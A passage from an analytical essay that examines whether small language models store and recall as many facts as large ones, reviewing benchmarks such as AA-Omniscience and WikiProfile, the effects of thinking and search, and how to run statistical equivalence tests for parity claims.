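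The models answer without tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model sorts the responses into four groups: $c$ correct, $p$ partially correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ not attempted. If the key is 24.8, for example, an answer of 25 is partially correct. Jackson and colleagues then calculate three scores:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}$$

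$$\text{Omniscience Index} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly. The index subtracts a point for every wrong answer and runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. It is the share of these that the model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all.

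Two invented models with 100 questions each show how much the choice of score matters.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Accuracy | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 20 | 20 | 60 | 20% | 0 | 25% |
| Bold model | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40% | 0 | 67% |

Both have an index of 0, although the bold model has shown twice as much knowledge. The hallucination rate even favours the cautious model. If a developer claimed that the two were equal on a knowledge test, citing the index, the numbers would be correct and the conclusion about knowledge would be wrong. (The cautious model may know more than it showed, but nothing in its results proves it.)

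A model that declined every question would also score 0. Jackson and colleagues point out that it would have come fourth among the 36 models they tested, because only three had an index above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered more questions correctly, 39 percent to Claude's 36, but it had a hallucination rate of 81 percent, which by the formulas above puts its index at about −10.

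The test depends heavily on language models. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 may suit other GPT-5 models better. Their instructions to the grader also contradict themselves, requiring a number to match the key to the last significant figure but including an example that accepts 1.75 for a height the key gives as 1.73 metres. Such errors probably affect all models about equally, but they are a good reason not to give much weight to a difference of a point or two.

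### General capability and stored knowledge

Jackson and colleagues conclude that a model's overall intelligence doesn't reliably predict whether it has strong embedded knowledge or a low hallucination rate. They compared the Omniscience Index with the company's index of general capability, which at the time combined ten tests, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and several coding tests. Their main example is Llama 3.1 405B, a large model Meta released in 2024. Newer models such as Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast scored higher on general capability, but Llama had a higher Omniscience Index.

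This example supports only half of Jackson and colleagues' conclusion. They put Llama 3.1 405B among the models with "lower knowledge and higher reliability", so it did well mainly because it seldom gave wrong answers. The example shows that a generally capable model may guess too much, but not that an older model with modest general scores stores unusually many facts.

HLE-Diamond is more informative about knowledge because it tests knowledge and reasoning separately. It contains 500 questions for each, taken from an expert-level exam called Humanity's Last Exam. None are multiple-choice, so models can't raise their scores by guessing among options. Artificial Analysis ran the test without tools on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, two of the strongest models of October 2026. Both got 78 percent of the reasoning questions right, but Claude got 58 percent of the knowledge questions right and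 GPT-6 Astra 50 percent. With 500 questions, an 8-point gap is probably not due to chance. The Phi models are a more extreme case, since their developers deliberately gave up knowledge for reasoning.

Chat benchmark scores and scores on answer-key tests tend to rise together across models of very different strength, as the correlations with chat rankings also showed. But a developer can improve one without the other, and the developer of a small model has good reason to do so.

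### Results in late 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original AA-Omniscience with version 1.1, which the company says has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. In the company's index of general capability, accuracy on this test counts for 10 percent and avoiding hallucinations for 5 percent. With those weights, the cautious and bold models from the invented example would still score almost the same, at 5.75 and 5.67 points.

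The best accuracy has risen quickly. It was 39 percent in Jackson and colleagues' paper, and Artificial Analysis later measured 57 percent for GPT-5.5 on the original version. On version 1.1, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79 percent accuracy and an index of 67. Scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable, but version 1.1 is unlikely to be easier, because the easiest questions were removed.

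These results may be consistent with Li's finding of almost no improvement in recall among open models of a fixed size. The developers of the leading models don't publish model sizes, so the newer models may be larger. They may also be better trained or benefit more from reasoning before they answer, and we can't tell from the scores alone which of these explanations apply.

Even the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, guesses a lot. Its accuracy of 79 percent and index of 67 imply that it answered about 12 percent of the questions incorrectly, and that about 9 percent were partially correct or not attempted. It therefore gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it failed to get right.

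Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4 percent each. LFM3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters judging by its name, is third at 8 percent. A model can get a rate this low by declining to answer nearly every question. For example, a model that answered 5 of 100 questions correctly would have a rate of about 8 percent if it gave 8 wrong answers and declined the other 87. LFM3-1.7B's developer could truthfully announce that it hallucinates less than almost every large model, but that would be no evidence that it knows as much.

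## Probing the same fact in several ways: stored, recalled, recognised or looked up

Tests like SimpleQA usually include only one question about each fact. A wrong answer may mean that the model never stored the fact, or that it stored the fact but couldn't recall it for that question. For example, a model may correctly answer that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. Researchers call this the reversal curse.

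Someone who claims that a small model knows as much as a large one could argue that the small model has stored as many facts, and that its recall score is low only because it is worse at retrieving them. To test this, researchers have to ask about the same fact in several ways.

### Ten questions about one fact

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI this way. Its benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the facts, wrote ten questions about each, and used Google Search to check that each question had only one right answer. If any question failed, the team dropped the fact.

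One of the facts is that bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

| What the model gets | Right answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The article's opening, cut off just before the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson | Encoding |
| The same text, followed by a question asking for the name | Bobby Paterson | Encoding |
| Only a question asking who the bassist was, in two wordings | Bobby Paterson | Recall |
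| Only a question asking which band Paterson formed with the three, in two wordings | Love and Money | Recall |
| The four recall questions again, each with four options | As above | Recognition |

The encoding tests resemble the training text that probably contained the fact. If the model can complete that text correctly, the fact is presumably stored in its parameters. The recall questions leave out the familiar text, and the last two also ask for the fact in the reverse direction.

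Every model answered each question eight times without thinking and eight times with it. Thinking means that the model writes intermediate text before it answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro then graded the answers, and a question's score was

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

where $c_q$ is the number of correct answers and $i_q$ the number of incorrect ones. Refusals and partly correct answers don't count, so a cautious model isn't penalised as it was in Li's test of 93 open models. A model encodes a fact if $g(q)$ is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tests, always without thinking, because with thinking it might work the answer out. It knows a fact if $g(q)$ is above 0.5 on all four recall questions.

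Each fact then gets one of five profiles for each model. A fact that the model neither encodes nor knows is an encoding failure. A fact that the model encodes counts as direct recall if it knows the fact without thinking, as recall with thinking if it knows the fact only with thinking, and as a recall failure if it doesn't know the fact either way. The fifth profile, inference without encoding, is for facts that the model doesn't encode but knows with thinking, perhaps because it derived them from other facts.

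### Stored facts and accessible facts

The table shows the percentage of facts with each of the four main profiles for seven of the 13 models. The last column is the direct-recall figure divided by the share of facts that the model encodes. The number in each Gemma 3 model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Directly recalled, as a share of encoded facts |
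|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 | 24 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3 | 32.8 | 7.4 | 23.6 | 37 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 47 |
| GPT-5 mini | 14.0 | 19.0 | 20.3 | 43.5 | 53 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 65 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 74 |

GPT-5 encodes 95 percent of the facts, and Gemini 3 Pro encodes 98 percent. But GPT-5 encodes 34 percent of all the facts without being able to recall them directly, and for Gemini 3 Pro the figure is 26 percent. With thinking, these figures fall to 12 and 11 percent. For the strongest models, most errors on these facts are therefore failures of recall.

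However, the definitions exaggerate the difference between encoding and recall. A model needs to pass only one of two tests to encode a fact, but must pass all four to know it. If a model had a 90 percent chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would encode 99 percent of the facts and know only 66 percent ($0.9^4$). Results on the same fact aren't independent, so the real effect is smaller, but it still shows in GPT-5's results. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9 percent of its encoded facts when the question ran in the original direction and 74 percent when it was reversed. The table gives only 65 percent because the definition requires both.

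Gemma 3 4B can't complete 57 percent of the facts even when given the article's text, compared with 23 percent for the 27-billion-parameter version. This is strong evidence against the idea that a small model has stored as much as a large one but can't recall it.

The larger Gemma models both store more facts and recall a larger share of the facts they store. Direct recall rises from 6 percent of encoded facts in the smallest model to 47 percent in the largest, even though the small models' encoded facts are probably the better-known ones, which should be easier to recall. Calderon and colleagues conclude instead that greater size increases what a model stores but doesn't necessarily improve what it can access. They cite recall failures, which rise from 13 percent of all facts in the smallest model to about 32 percent in the largest. But only an encoded fact can count as a recall failure,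 and the smallest model encodes very few.

Failing both encoding tests doesn't prove that a model lacks the fact. For 3.2 percent of the facts, GPT-5 mini failed both tests but still answered all four recall questions correctly with thinking. It may have inferred the answers, or the tests may have missed facts it had stored. A model might also pass the tests without having stored the fact, by guessing the missing name from clues in the text, though the team tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

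Without answer options, almost all the models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones. When they had to recognise the answer among four options, nine of the 13 did better on reversed questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the connection in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

Elimination may explain part of this. In the multiple-choice version of the reversed question about Paterson, one of the four options is Friends Again, which the question names as the other musicians' former band. A model can rule that out without knowing anything about Love and Money. The result is still a reason to be cautious about parity claims based on multiple-choice exams, because a model may recognise many answers that it couldn't have given without seeing the options.

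### Why rare facts seem to be stored after all

Earlier evidence suggested that small models lack obscure facts because they have limited storage and see each one only a few times in training. Calderon and colleagues seem to contradict this by concluding that models often encode rare facts but can't recall them. They compared facts from the most-read fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-read fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 percent of the popular facts and 94.5 percent of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6 percent of the popular ones and 63.3 percent of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points.

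The conflict mostly disappears when the models are separated by size. The gap in recall was substantially larger than the gap in encoding for 10 of the 13 models, and the three exceptions were the Gemma models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters. The evidence still suggests that many rare facts are missing from small models.

The "rare" facts here are less obscure than those in Li's test, where some questions ask when a particular museum opened. Every WikiProfile fact comes from the opening of a Wikipedia article, and developers usually make sure that Wikipedia is in their training text. Calderon and colleagues describe the facts as relatively prominent and warn that their findings may not apply to other sources. A frontier model that encodes 98 percent of these facts may encode far fewer of those that appear only in a local newspaper or a technical manual. Gemma 3 4B encodes fewer than half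 of the WikiProfile facts and would probably do even worse on obscure ones.

### What thinking recovers

Thinking helps with mathematics because the model can work in steps, but it's less obvious why it should help with recalling a bassist's name. In models trained to think, thinking recovered roughly 40 to 65 percent of the facts that the models encoded but didn't directly know, and only about 5 to 15 percent of the facts they didn't encode (the upper end is 20 in one passage of the paper). Thinking therefore seems mainly to help a model reach facts it has already stored.

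It helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts rose by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested why thinking before answering helps a model recall facts. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. The model's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was 26.2 percent with this filler and 20.6 percent with no thinking. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about people, places and works, it was 55.4 percent with the filler and 45.7 percent with no thinking. Since the filler contains no information, the extra computation must have helped. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit began to shrink after about 2,000 tokens.

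Real thinking helped more than filler, and this seems to be because the model recalled related facts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without thinking. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The team then turned thinking off and gave the model the list without the statement that named the tenth king. The model still answered correctly, but filler of the same length didn't help.

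Such a list can also lead a model to a wrong answer, because it may contain invented facts. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4 percent of answers were right when every fact in the thinking was correct, and 26.4 percent when at least one was false. Part of this difference arises because hard questions lead to errors in both the thinking and the answer, but Gekhman and colleagues still found a difference, though a smaller one, when they compared attempts at the same question.

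A comparison between a small and a large model can be badly misleading if only one of them is allowed to think. GPT-5 mini knew 67.3 percent of the WikiProfile facts with thinking, more than the 61.8 percent that GPT-5 knew without it. With thinking, GPT-5 knew 84.1 percent. Thinking raised both models' scores but hardly narrowed the gap between them, which was 18 points without thinking and 17 with it.

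The other problem is that models differ in how well their developers have trained them to think. The Gemma 3 models had no such training. Calderon and colleagues prompted them to reason step by step, which made the three larger ones more likely to get at least one of eight answers right but less likely to be right consistently. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that even reasoning models, by default, don't reason as well as they can when recalling facts, and that reinforcement learning can improve their access to stored facts.

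### Reading an answer and knowing it

All of these tests are closed-book. A model that is given a text containing the answer needs to understand the text but doesn't need to have stored the fact. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) measured the difference in nanochat, a family of small models whose training text is public. They searched the 97 million training documents for answers to questions from Natural Questions and SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They found documents that answer 66 percent of the questions in Natural Questions and 71 percent of those in SQuAD.

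The table covers only those questions, so the training text contained every answer. Each range gives the lowest and highest percentage of correct answers among two or three versions of the model. Another language model checked the answers against the key.

| Parameters | Natural Questions, closed-book | With a passage from the training text | SQuAD, closed-book | With the original Wikipedia passage |
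|---|---|---|---|---|
| 561 million | 0.5–1.4 | 1.6–2.3 | 0.2–1.1 | 4.0–8.1 |
| 1.9 billion | 22.4–22.6 | 47.6–49.2 | 16.9–17.3 | 73.6–74.0 |
| 2.2 billion | 27.1–28.3 | 52.2–52.8 | 21.0–22.8 | 74.9–77.9 |

Even the largest of these models could answer little more than a quarter of the Natural Questions from memory. In the two larger sizes, accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than 50 supporting documents in the training data as on questions with one to five.

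Supplying the passage helped far more than adding 300 million parameters, except for the smallest model. On SQuAD, the 1.9-billion-parameter model answered 74 percent of the questions with the passage, while the larger model answered at most 23 percent without it. Gu and colleagues write that smaller models benefit more from a supplied text, but this is true only of the ratio between the scores with and without the text. A model that doubles its score from about 1 percent to 2 still can't do the task.

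Stored knowledge may help a model understand a text even when the text contains the answer. Given the passage, the best 2.2-billion-parameter model scored 78 percent on SQuAD questions whose answers appeared in the training documents and 74 percent on those whose answers did not. The gap may instead arise because the second group of questions is harder.

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, went further and tried to train models that know almost no facts but can still read. They replaced the names of people, places and other entities in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184. For each model trained on this text, they trained an identical one on the original. The two 3-billion-parameter models scored as follows on SQuAD and on LAMA, a test of simple facts.

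| Percentage correct | Trained on ordinary text | Trained on anonymised text |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, closed-book | 40.3 | 3.8 |
| SQuAD, closed-book | 39.7 | 1.9 |
| LAMA, with supporting text | 46.8 | 49.8 |
| SQuAD, with supporting text | 50.5 | 53.9 |

The model with almost no closed-book recall was slightly better than the other model at answering from a text. If we had only the scores with supporting text, the two models would seem to know about the same amount.

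The near-zero closed-book scores are partly an effect of the method, because Cohen and colleagues also replaced the names in the test questions and restored them in the answers. No model can recall where a person was born if their name has been replaced with PERSON1, and a name that isn't in the question can't be restored in the answer. The closed-book scores therefore don't measure exactly how much the model had stored. But the scores with supporting text show that reading comprehension doesn't depend on stored facts about named people and places.

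The same pattern held when the models could search Wikipedia. With 1.7 billion parameters and more training text, the anonymised model scored 44.9 on Natural Questions and the ordinary one 38.2. The anonymised model may have scored higher partly because it searched more often, on 56 percent of the questions compared with 41 percent.

### When search can replace stored facts

OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025) reports that with web search, GPT-4o answered 90 percent of SimpleQA's questions correctly and GPT-4o mini 88 percent. Without search, Wei and colleagues had measured 38 and 9 percent, so search cut GPT-4o's lead from about 30 points to 2.

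*The FACTS Leaderboard* covers more models and has separate tests for stored facts and for search.

| Model | Stored facts | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.9 |
| Grok 4 | 58.6 | 75.3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7 | 60.0 |

The gaps between the models are much smaller in the second column. GPT-5 leads GPT-5 mini by 10 points there, compared with 40 in the first. The larger model still leads in all three pairs. The two columns come from different questions, so the difference between them doesn't measure the gain from search.

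SimpleQA is close to the ideal case for a small model with a search engine. Each question names its subject, a web page contains the answer, and the model only has to copy a name or a date. Search works less well when a question takes several steps. In *Search, Do not Guess*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from more than one article. The 1.7-billion-parameter model knew less than the 32-billion-parameter model, but it searched 1.7 times per question on average, compared with 3 for the larger model, and frequently made up an answer instead.

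The team then trained the small model to search for every piece of information it needed. Its score on HotpotQA, measured by word overlap with the right answer, rose from 42.3 to 58.2, almost as high as the large model's 60.3. On BrowseComp-Plus, which requires much longer searches, the small model still scored at most about 10, compared with 21 for the large one.

Part of the difficulty is finding the right text. A 1.7-billion-parameter model answered 47.9 percent of questions correctly when it searched for itself, and 74.7 percent when Liu and colleagues gave it the evidence that the large model had found. But they supplied this evidence only for questions that the large model had answered correctly. Those questions are probably easier, so better evidence explains only some of the increase.

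Small models are also bad at judging when they can do without search. In another experiment, the models answered from memory the 5 percent of search queries they were most confident about. The large model's score fell by 0.3 points and the small one's by at least 4.8.

A few results are less encouraging about whether small models can use what they find. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model passages containing the answers to questions it had got wrong, and it still answered only 14.6 percent of them correctly. But the passages came from a sample of about 2 percent of Wikipedia and only had to contain the words of the answer, so a passage could mention South Carolina without saying who won a basketball championship. Results were much better in *NanoKnow*, where a language model had checked that the passages answered the questions,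 which suggests that poor passages were a large part of the problem.

Irrelevant text does lower accuracy, though. In *NanoKnow*, one of the 1.9-billion-parameter models answered 49 percent of the Natural Questions correctly when given only a relevant passage, but 38 percent when four irrelevant passages separated that passage from the question. A small model therefore depends on a search engine that returns few irrelevant pages.

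Looking up a fact is hardest when the request doesn't indicate what to search for. The AA-Omniscience question about the Privy Council case on remoteness of damage would make a good search query. But a client who describes a broken contract and a chain of losses won't use the term "remoteness of damage". The model can search for the leading case only if it has already learned that the law limits compensation for remote losses. Similarly, if a user asks a model to polish an essay that gives the wrong year for a treaty, the model has no reason to check the date unless it already recognises that the year may be wrong.

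## Testing a claim of equal knowledge on two models

In April 2026, Google announced that Gemma 4 outcompetes models 20 times its size, referring to votes on Arena. Closed-book recall scores now exist for Gemma 4 and several of the larger models it tied with or beat there, so we can check whether it also matches or beats them in recalling stored facts.

### Six pairs with similar chat ratings

The table shows six pairs of open models, with the small model's figure first in each column. The Arena ratings are from Google's chart of early April 2026. "Recall" is the score on Li's questions, which span seven tiers of obscurity. The expected gap assumes 15.9 points for each tenfold increase in model size. The last column shows accuracy on the original AA-Omniscience, mostly from early 2026.

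| Small and large model | Arena rating | Recall | Gap in recall | Gap expected from size | AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, GLM-5 (744B) | 1451, 1456 | 47.0, 73.7 | 26.7 | 21.9 | at most 28, 26.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek V3.2 (671B) | 1451, 1425 | 47.0, 65.9 | 18.9 | 21.2 | at most 28, 28.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5-397B | 1451, 1450 | 47.0, 64.7 | 17.7 | 17.6 | at most 28, 31.4 |
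| Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-122B | 1404, 1416 | 51.8, 61.3 | 9.5 | 10.4 | 21.0, 24.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B, gpt-oss-120b | 1365, 1354 | 46.5, 56.4 | 9.9 | 10.3 | 12.5, 21.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, gpt-oss-120b | 1404, 1354 | 51.8, 56.4 | 4.6 | 10.3 | 21.0, 21.5 |

Based on the ratings, the small model should win between 48 and 57 percent of votes in each pair. But the large model recalled more of Li's facts in all six pairs. The average gap was 14.6 points, close to the 15.3 predicted from size alone. Knowing that two models had tied on Arena would therefore hardly have improved a guess about their recall based on their sizes. However, the six pairs came from only eight models, and the average gap could easily be different for another six.

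The settings don't match perfectly. Arena users voted on Gemma 4 with thinking on, but Li tested it with thinking off. Li also tested GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 without thinking, but the Qwen3.5 models and gpt-oss-120b with it. Even the largest gain from thinking in Li's comparisons, 17.3 points, would only bring Gemma 4 to 64.3, almost level with Qwen3.5-397B and still 9 points behind GLM-5. The average gain was far smaller, so thinking probably accounts for little of these gaps. (The DeepSeek model on Arena was an experimental version of V3.2. The AA-Omniscience figure is for that version, but Li's is for the later release.)

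AA-Omniscience provides a check with thinking turned on. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis reported an index of −45 for Gemma 4 31B. The index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Gemma 4 got at most (100 − 45)/2, or about 28 percent, of the questions right. Qwen3.5-397B got 31.4 percent right, so it showed more knowledge on this test too.

GLM-5 got only 26.9 percent, so the upper limit can't confirm or rule out parity for that pair. GLM-5 leads Qwen3.5-397B by 9 points on Li's questions but trails it by more than 4 points on AA-Omniscience. The results may differ because the prompt used by Jackson and colleagues encourages models to abstain, or because the two tests cover different facts. Either way, it's risky to judge a parity claim by a single test.

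The last pair shows that a small model can come close to a much larger one in recall. Qwen3.5-27B scores half a point below gpt-oss-120b on AA-Omniscience, though gpt-oss-120b has more than four times as many parameters. On Li's questions, Qwen3.5-27B trails by 4.6 points, less than half the expected gap, and scores like a typical model of 55 billion parameters. But Gemma 3 27B, which also had about the same Arena rating as gpt-oss-120b, trailed it by at least 9 points on both tests.

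### How to test for equality

A developer who uses a short test can easily miss a difference between two models. Suppose a large model gets 60 percent of 80 questions right, a small one gets 50 percent, and only one of them is right on 30 percent of the questions. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap then runs from about −2 to 22 percentage points. The developer could truthfully report no statistically significant difference, even though the large model might know far more.

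Equivalence testing, which drug regulators use to compare generic drugs with the originals, reverses the burden of proof. The tester chooses a margin $m$ in advance, the largest gap that would still count as equality. The models pass only if the data rule out a larger gap in either direction. In practice, the 90 percent interval for the gap has to lie entirely between $-m$ and $m$. (It is 90 percent and not 95 because this leaves a 5 percent risk of error at each end.)

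Both models answer the same questions, so only those on which exactly one of them is right affect the gap. Let $d$ be the share of such questions. If the models know equally much, the gap measured on $n$ questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{d/n}$. The number of questions required is then

$$n \approx \frac{d\,(1.645 + 1.282)^2}{m^2}$$

The 1.645 sets a 5 percent limit on the risk of wrongly declaring two models equal. The 1.282 gives two truly equal models an 80 percent chance of passing, with a 10 percent risk of failing at each end of the interval. With $d = 0.2$ and a margin of 3 points, the formula gives 0.2 × 8.57 / 0.0009, or about 1,900 questions.

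The same formula shows how small a margin existing tests can support, again with $d = 0.2$.

| Test | Questions | Smallest margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| As many questions as MT-Bench has conversations | 80 | 14.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 9.3 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 | 4.1 |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | 2.0 |
| AA-Omniscience, original version | 6,000 | 1.7 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 1.1 |

MT-Bench uses ratings from 1 to 10, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly. But even if all 80 of its conversations were factual questions with an answer key, they could only show that two models were within about 15 points of each other.

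The tester has to estimate $d$, the share of questions that only one model gets right, from a small trial run. If two models each know half the answers and overlap only by chance, $d$ is 0.5, and a 3-point margin takes about 4,800 questions. A small real deficit also raises the number needed. At a $d$ of 0.2, a small model that is 1 point behind needs about 3,100 questions for an 80 percent chance of passing. A developer who claims only that the small model knows at least as much has to rule out a gap in just one direction. If the models are equal, that takes about 1,400 questions at the same $d$.

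The margin should also depend on how hard the test is. In the AA-Omniscience results from Jackson and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b got 14.2 percent right and gpt-oss-120b got 15.7 percent, both at their low thinking setting. If we treat the two scores as independent, the 90 percent interval for the gap is 0.5 to 2.6 points, so the pair passes with a 3-point margin. But 3 points is almost a fifth of the large model's score. With a margin of a tenth of that score, or 1.6 points, the pair would fail.

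### Three possible results

To calculate the interval, let $b$ be the number of questions that only the large model got right and $c$ the number that only the small model got right. The gap is $g = (b - c)/n$, and its 90 percent interval is

$$g \pm 1.645\sqrt{\frac{d - g^2}{n}}$$

Here are three invented results for a test with 1,900 questions and a 3-point margin.

| Only the large model right | Only the small model right | Gap | 90 percent interval | Conclusion |
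|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 1.1 | −0.6 to 2.7 | Equal within the margin |
| 215 | 165 | 2.6 | 0.9 to 4.3 | Undecided |
| 240 | 140 | 5.3 | 3.6 to 6.9 | The large model knows more |

In the undecided case, the large model almost certainly knows more, but the difference may be too small to matter. Asking the models more questions is the only way to find out.

Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-120b produce two of these results. On AA-Omniscience, the interval is about −0.7 to 1.8 points, so they count as equal with a 3-point margin. On Li's questions it is about 2.5 to 6.7 points, which is undecided. (Both intervals treat the two scores as independent, because the published totals don't show which questions each model got right.)

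Zephyr's case is clearer. Its MMLU score of 61.4 percent was 8.4 points below that of Llama-2-Chat-70B. If we again treat the scores as independent, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.614 \times 0.386}{14{,}042} + \frac{0.698 \times 0.302}{14{,}042}} \approx 0.0056$$

The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about ±1.1 points. The true gap on questions like these is therefore between 7.3 and 9.5 points, and chance doesn't explain it. Using question-by-question results would probably narrow the interval, because the two models tend to fail on the same hard questions. The interval accounts only for chance in which questions are in the test. If some of the questions were in one model's training data, the calculation wouldn't show it.

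### Choosing the questions

These are the scores of Gemma 4 31B and GLM-5 on each of Li's tiers of obscurity.

| Tier | Example | Gemma 4 31B | GLM-5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The capital of Norway | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| 2 | The composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| 3 | The year of the Battle of Hastings | 68 | 97 | 29 |
| 4 | The year the journal *Cancer* first appeared | 34 | 89 | 55 |
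| 5 | The founding year of Eliot, Maine | 13 | 82 | 69 |
| 6 | The founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 9 | 30 | 21 |
| 7 | The country where Tadekho Hill is | 8 | 19 | 11 |

A test with only first- and second-tier questions would show that the two models know exactly the same amount, while one with only fifth-tier questions would show that GLM-5 knows six times as much. The tester should therefore sort the questions by obscurity, decide in advance how many of each kind to include, and publish the results for each tier.

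Neither of the two models should be used to sort the questions. Qwen3-235B was one of the six models that Li used to define the tiers, and a question could enter the top three tiers only if Qwen3-235B had got it wrong, so its scores there were bound to be low. In the seventh tier it scored 2 percent, while Qwen3.5-35B scored 15 percent. The same procedure raised Qwen3-235B's score on the fourth tier. Overall, it scored 54.7 and Qwen3.5-35B, a model nearly seven times smaller, scored 54.8, but the sorting makes this tie hard to interpret. For the same reason, the table of pairs leaves out Kimi K2.5, which defined the fifth tier, although it was only 4 rating points ahead of Gemma 4. Wikipedia page views are a safer basis for sorting because they don't depend on any model's answers.

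The questions should be new or private, so that neither model can have trained on them. The facts they cover should be old enough for both models to have seen them, or the test will favour the model with the later training cutoff. AA-Omniscience largely avoids this problem, since fewer than 2 percent of its questions depend on information that first became available in 2025. Li's procedure can generate a new set of questions about different subjects in a few hours of computing.

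Publishing a sample of the questions lets others check the test, and comparing each model's scores on the public and private questions can reveal contamination. For AA-Omniscience version 1.1, Artificial Analysis reports that the index was on average only 0.2 points lower on the public questions across 86 models. That average could hide contamination in one model, so the tester should check the public-private difference for each of the two models being compared.

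The answer key needs checking against a second source. Li compared Wikidata entries on obscure subjects with other websites and found that about 95 percent of founding years were right, but only 25 percent of company headquarters were, mostly because companies had moved. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one about the founding of "Putnam", which could mean a town in Connecticut or a county. Five questions were in the most obscure tier only because right answers to them had been marked wrong, and all five moved down to the fifth tier after Li corrected the key.

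Errors in the answer key make the small model look closer to the large one, because a model that knows the true answer loses a point when the key is wrong, while a model that doesn't know it loses nothing. This makes a real gap harder to find. A researcher who is careless about the key is therefore less likely to conclude that the models differ, but can be more likely to conclude that they're equivalent.

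### Running the two models

Both models have to answer without search, so that only stored facts count. The tester can guarantee this for open models by running them on a computer with no internet connection. If a model is available only through a company's servers, the tester can check for search by looking at its score on the seventh tier, which has the most obscure questions. None of the 201 models that Li tested got more than about 28 percent of that tier right, so a model that got most of it right would probably be looking up the answers.

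Both models also have to use the same amount of thinking. The two gpt-oss models illustrate this well because OpenAI lets users set the amount of thinking for each. These are their accuracies on AA-Omniscience.

| | Low thinking | High thinking |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 14.2 | 15.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15.7 | 21.5 |

A tester who compared the small model at high thinking with the large one at low thinking would find a gap of only 0.2 points. At equal settings, the gap is 1.5 points with low thinking and 6.0 with high thinking. The tester should therefore compare the models at low thinking and again at high thinking. If they are equal only at low thinking, the large model can recall more facts when it has time to think.

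Settings with the same name can mean different amounts of thinking in models from different companies. On Artificial Analysis's general capability index, Gemma 4 31B used 39 million tokens and Qwen3.5-27B used 98 million, both in their thinking modes. Giving both models the same token limit per answer is fairer than matching their settings by name.

The tester also needs one run in which both models must give their best guess and a second in which they may decline. The first measures how much the models know, and the second shows how well they recognise what they don't know. Li counted refusals as wrong but also published how often each model gave a wrong answer rather than declining. Readers can therefore calculate the highest score a model could have got if it had known the answer to every question it declined.

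| Model | Actual score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.0 | 57.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43.5 | 49.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56.4 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.4 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.4 | 93.4 |

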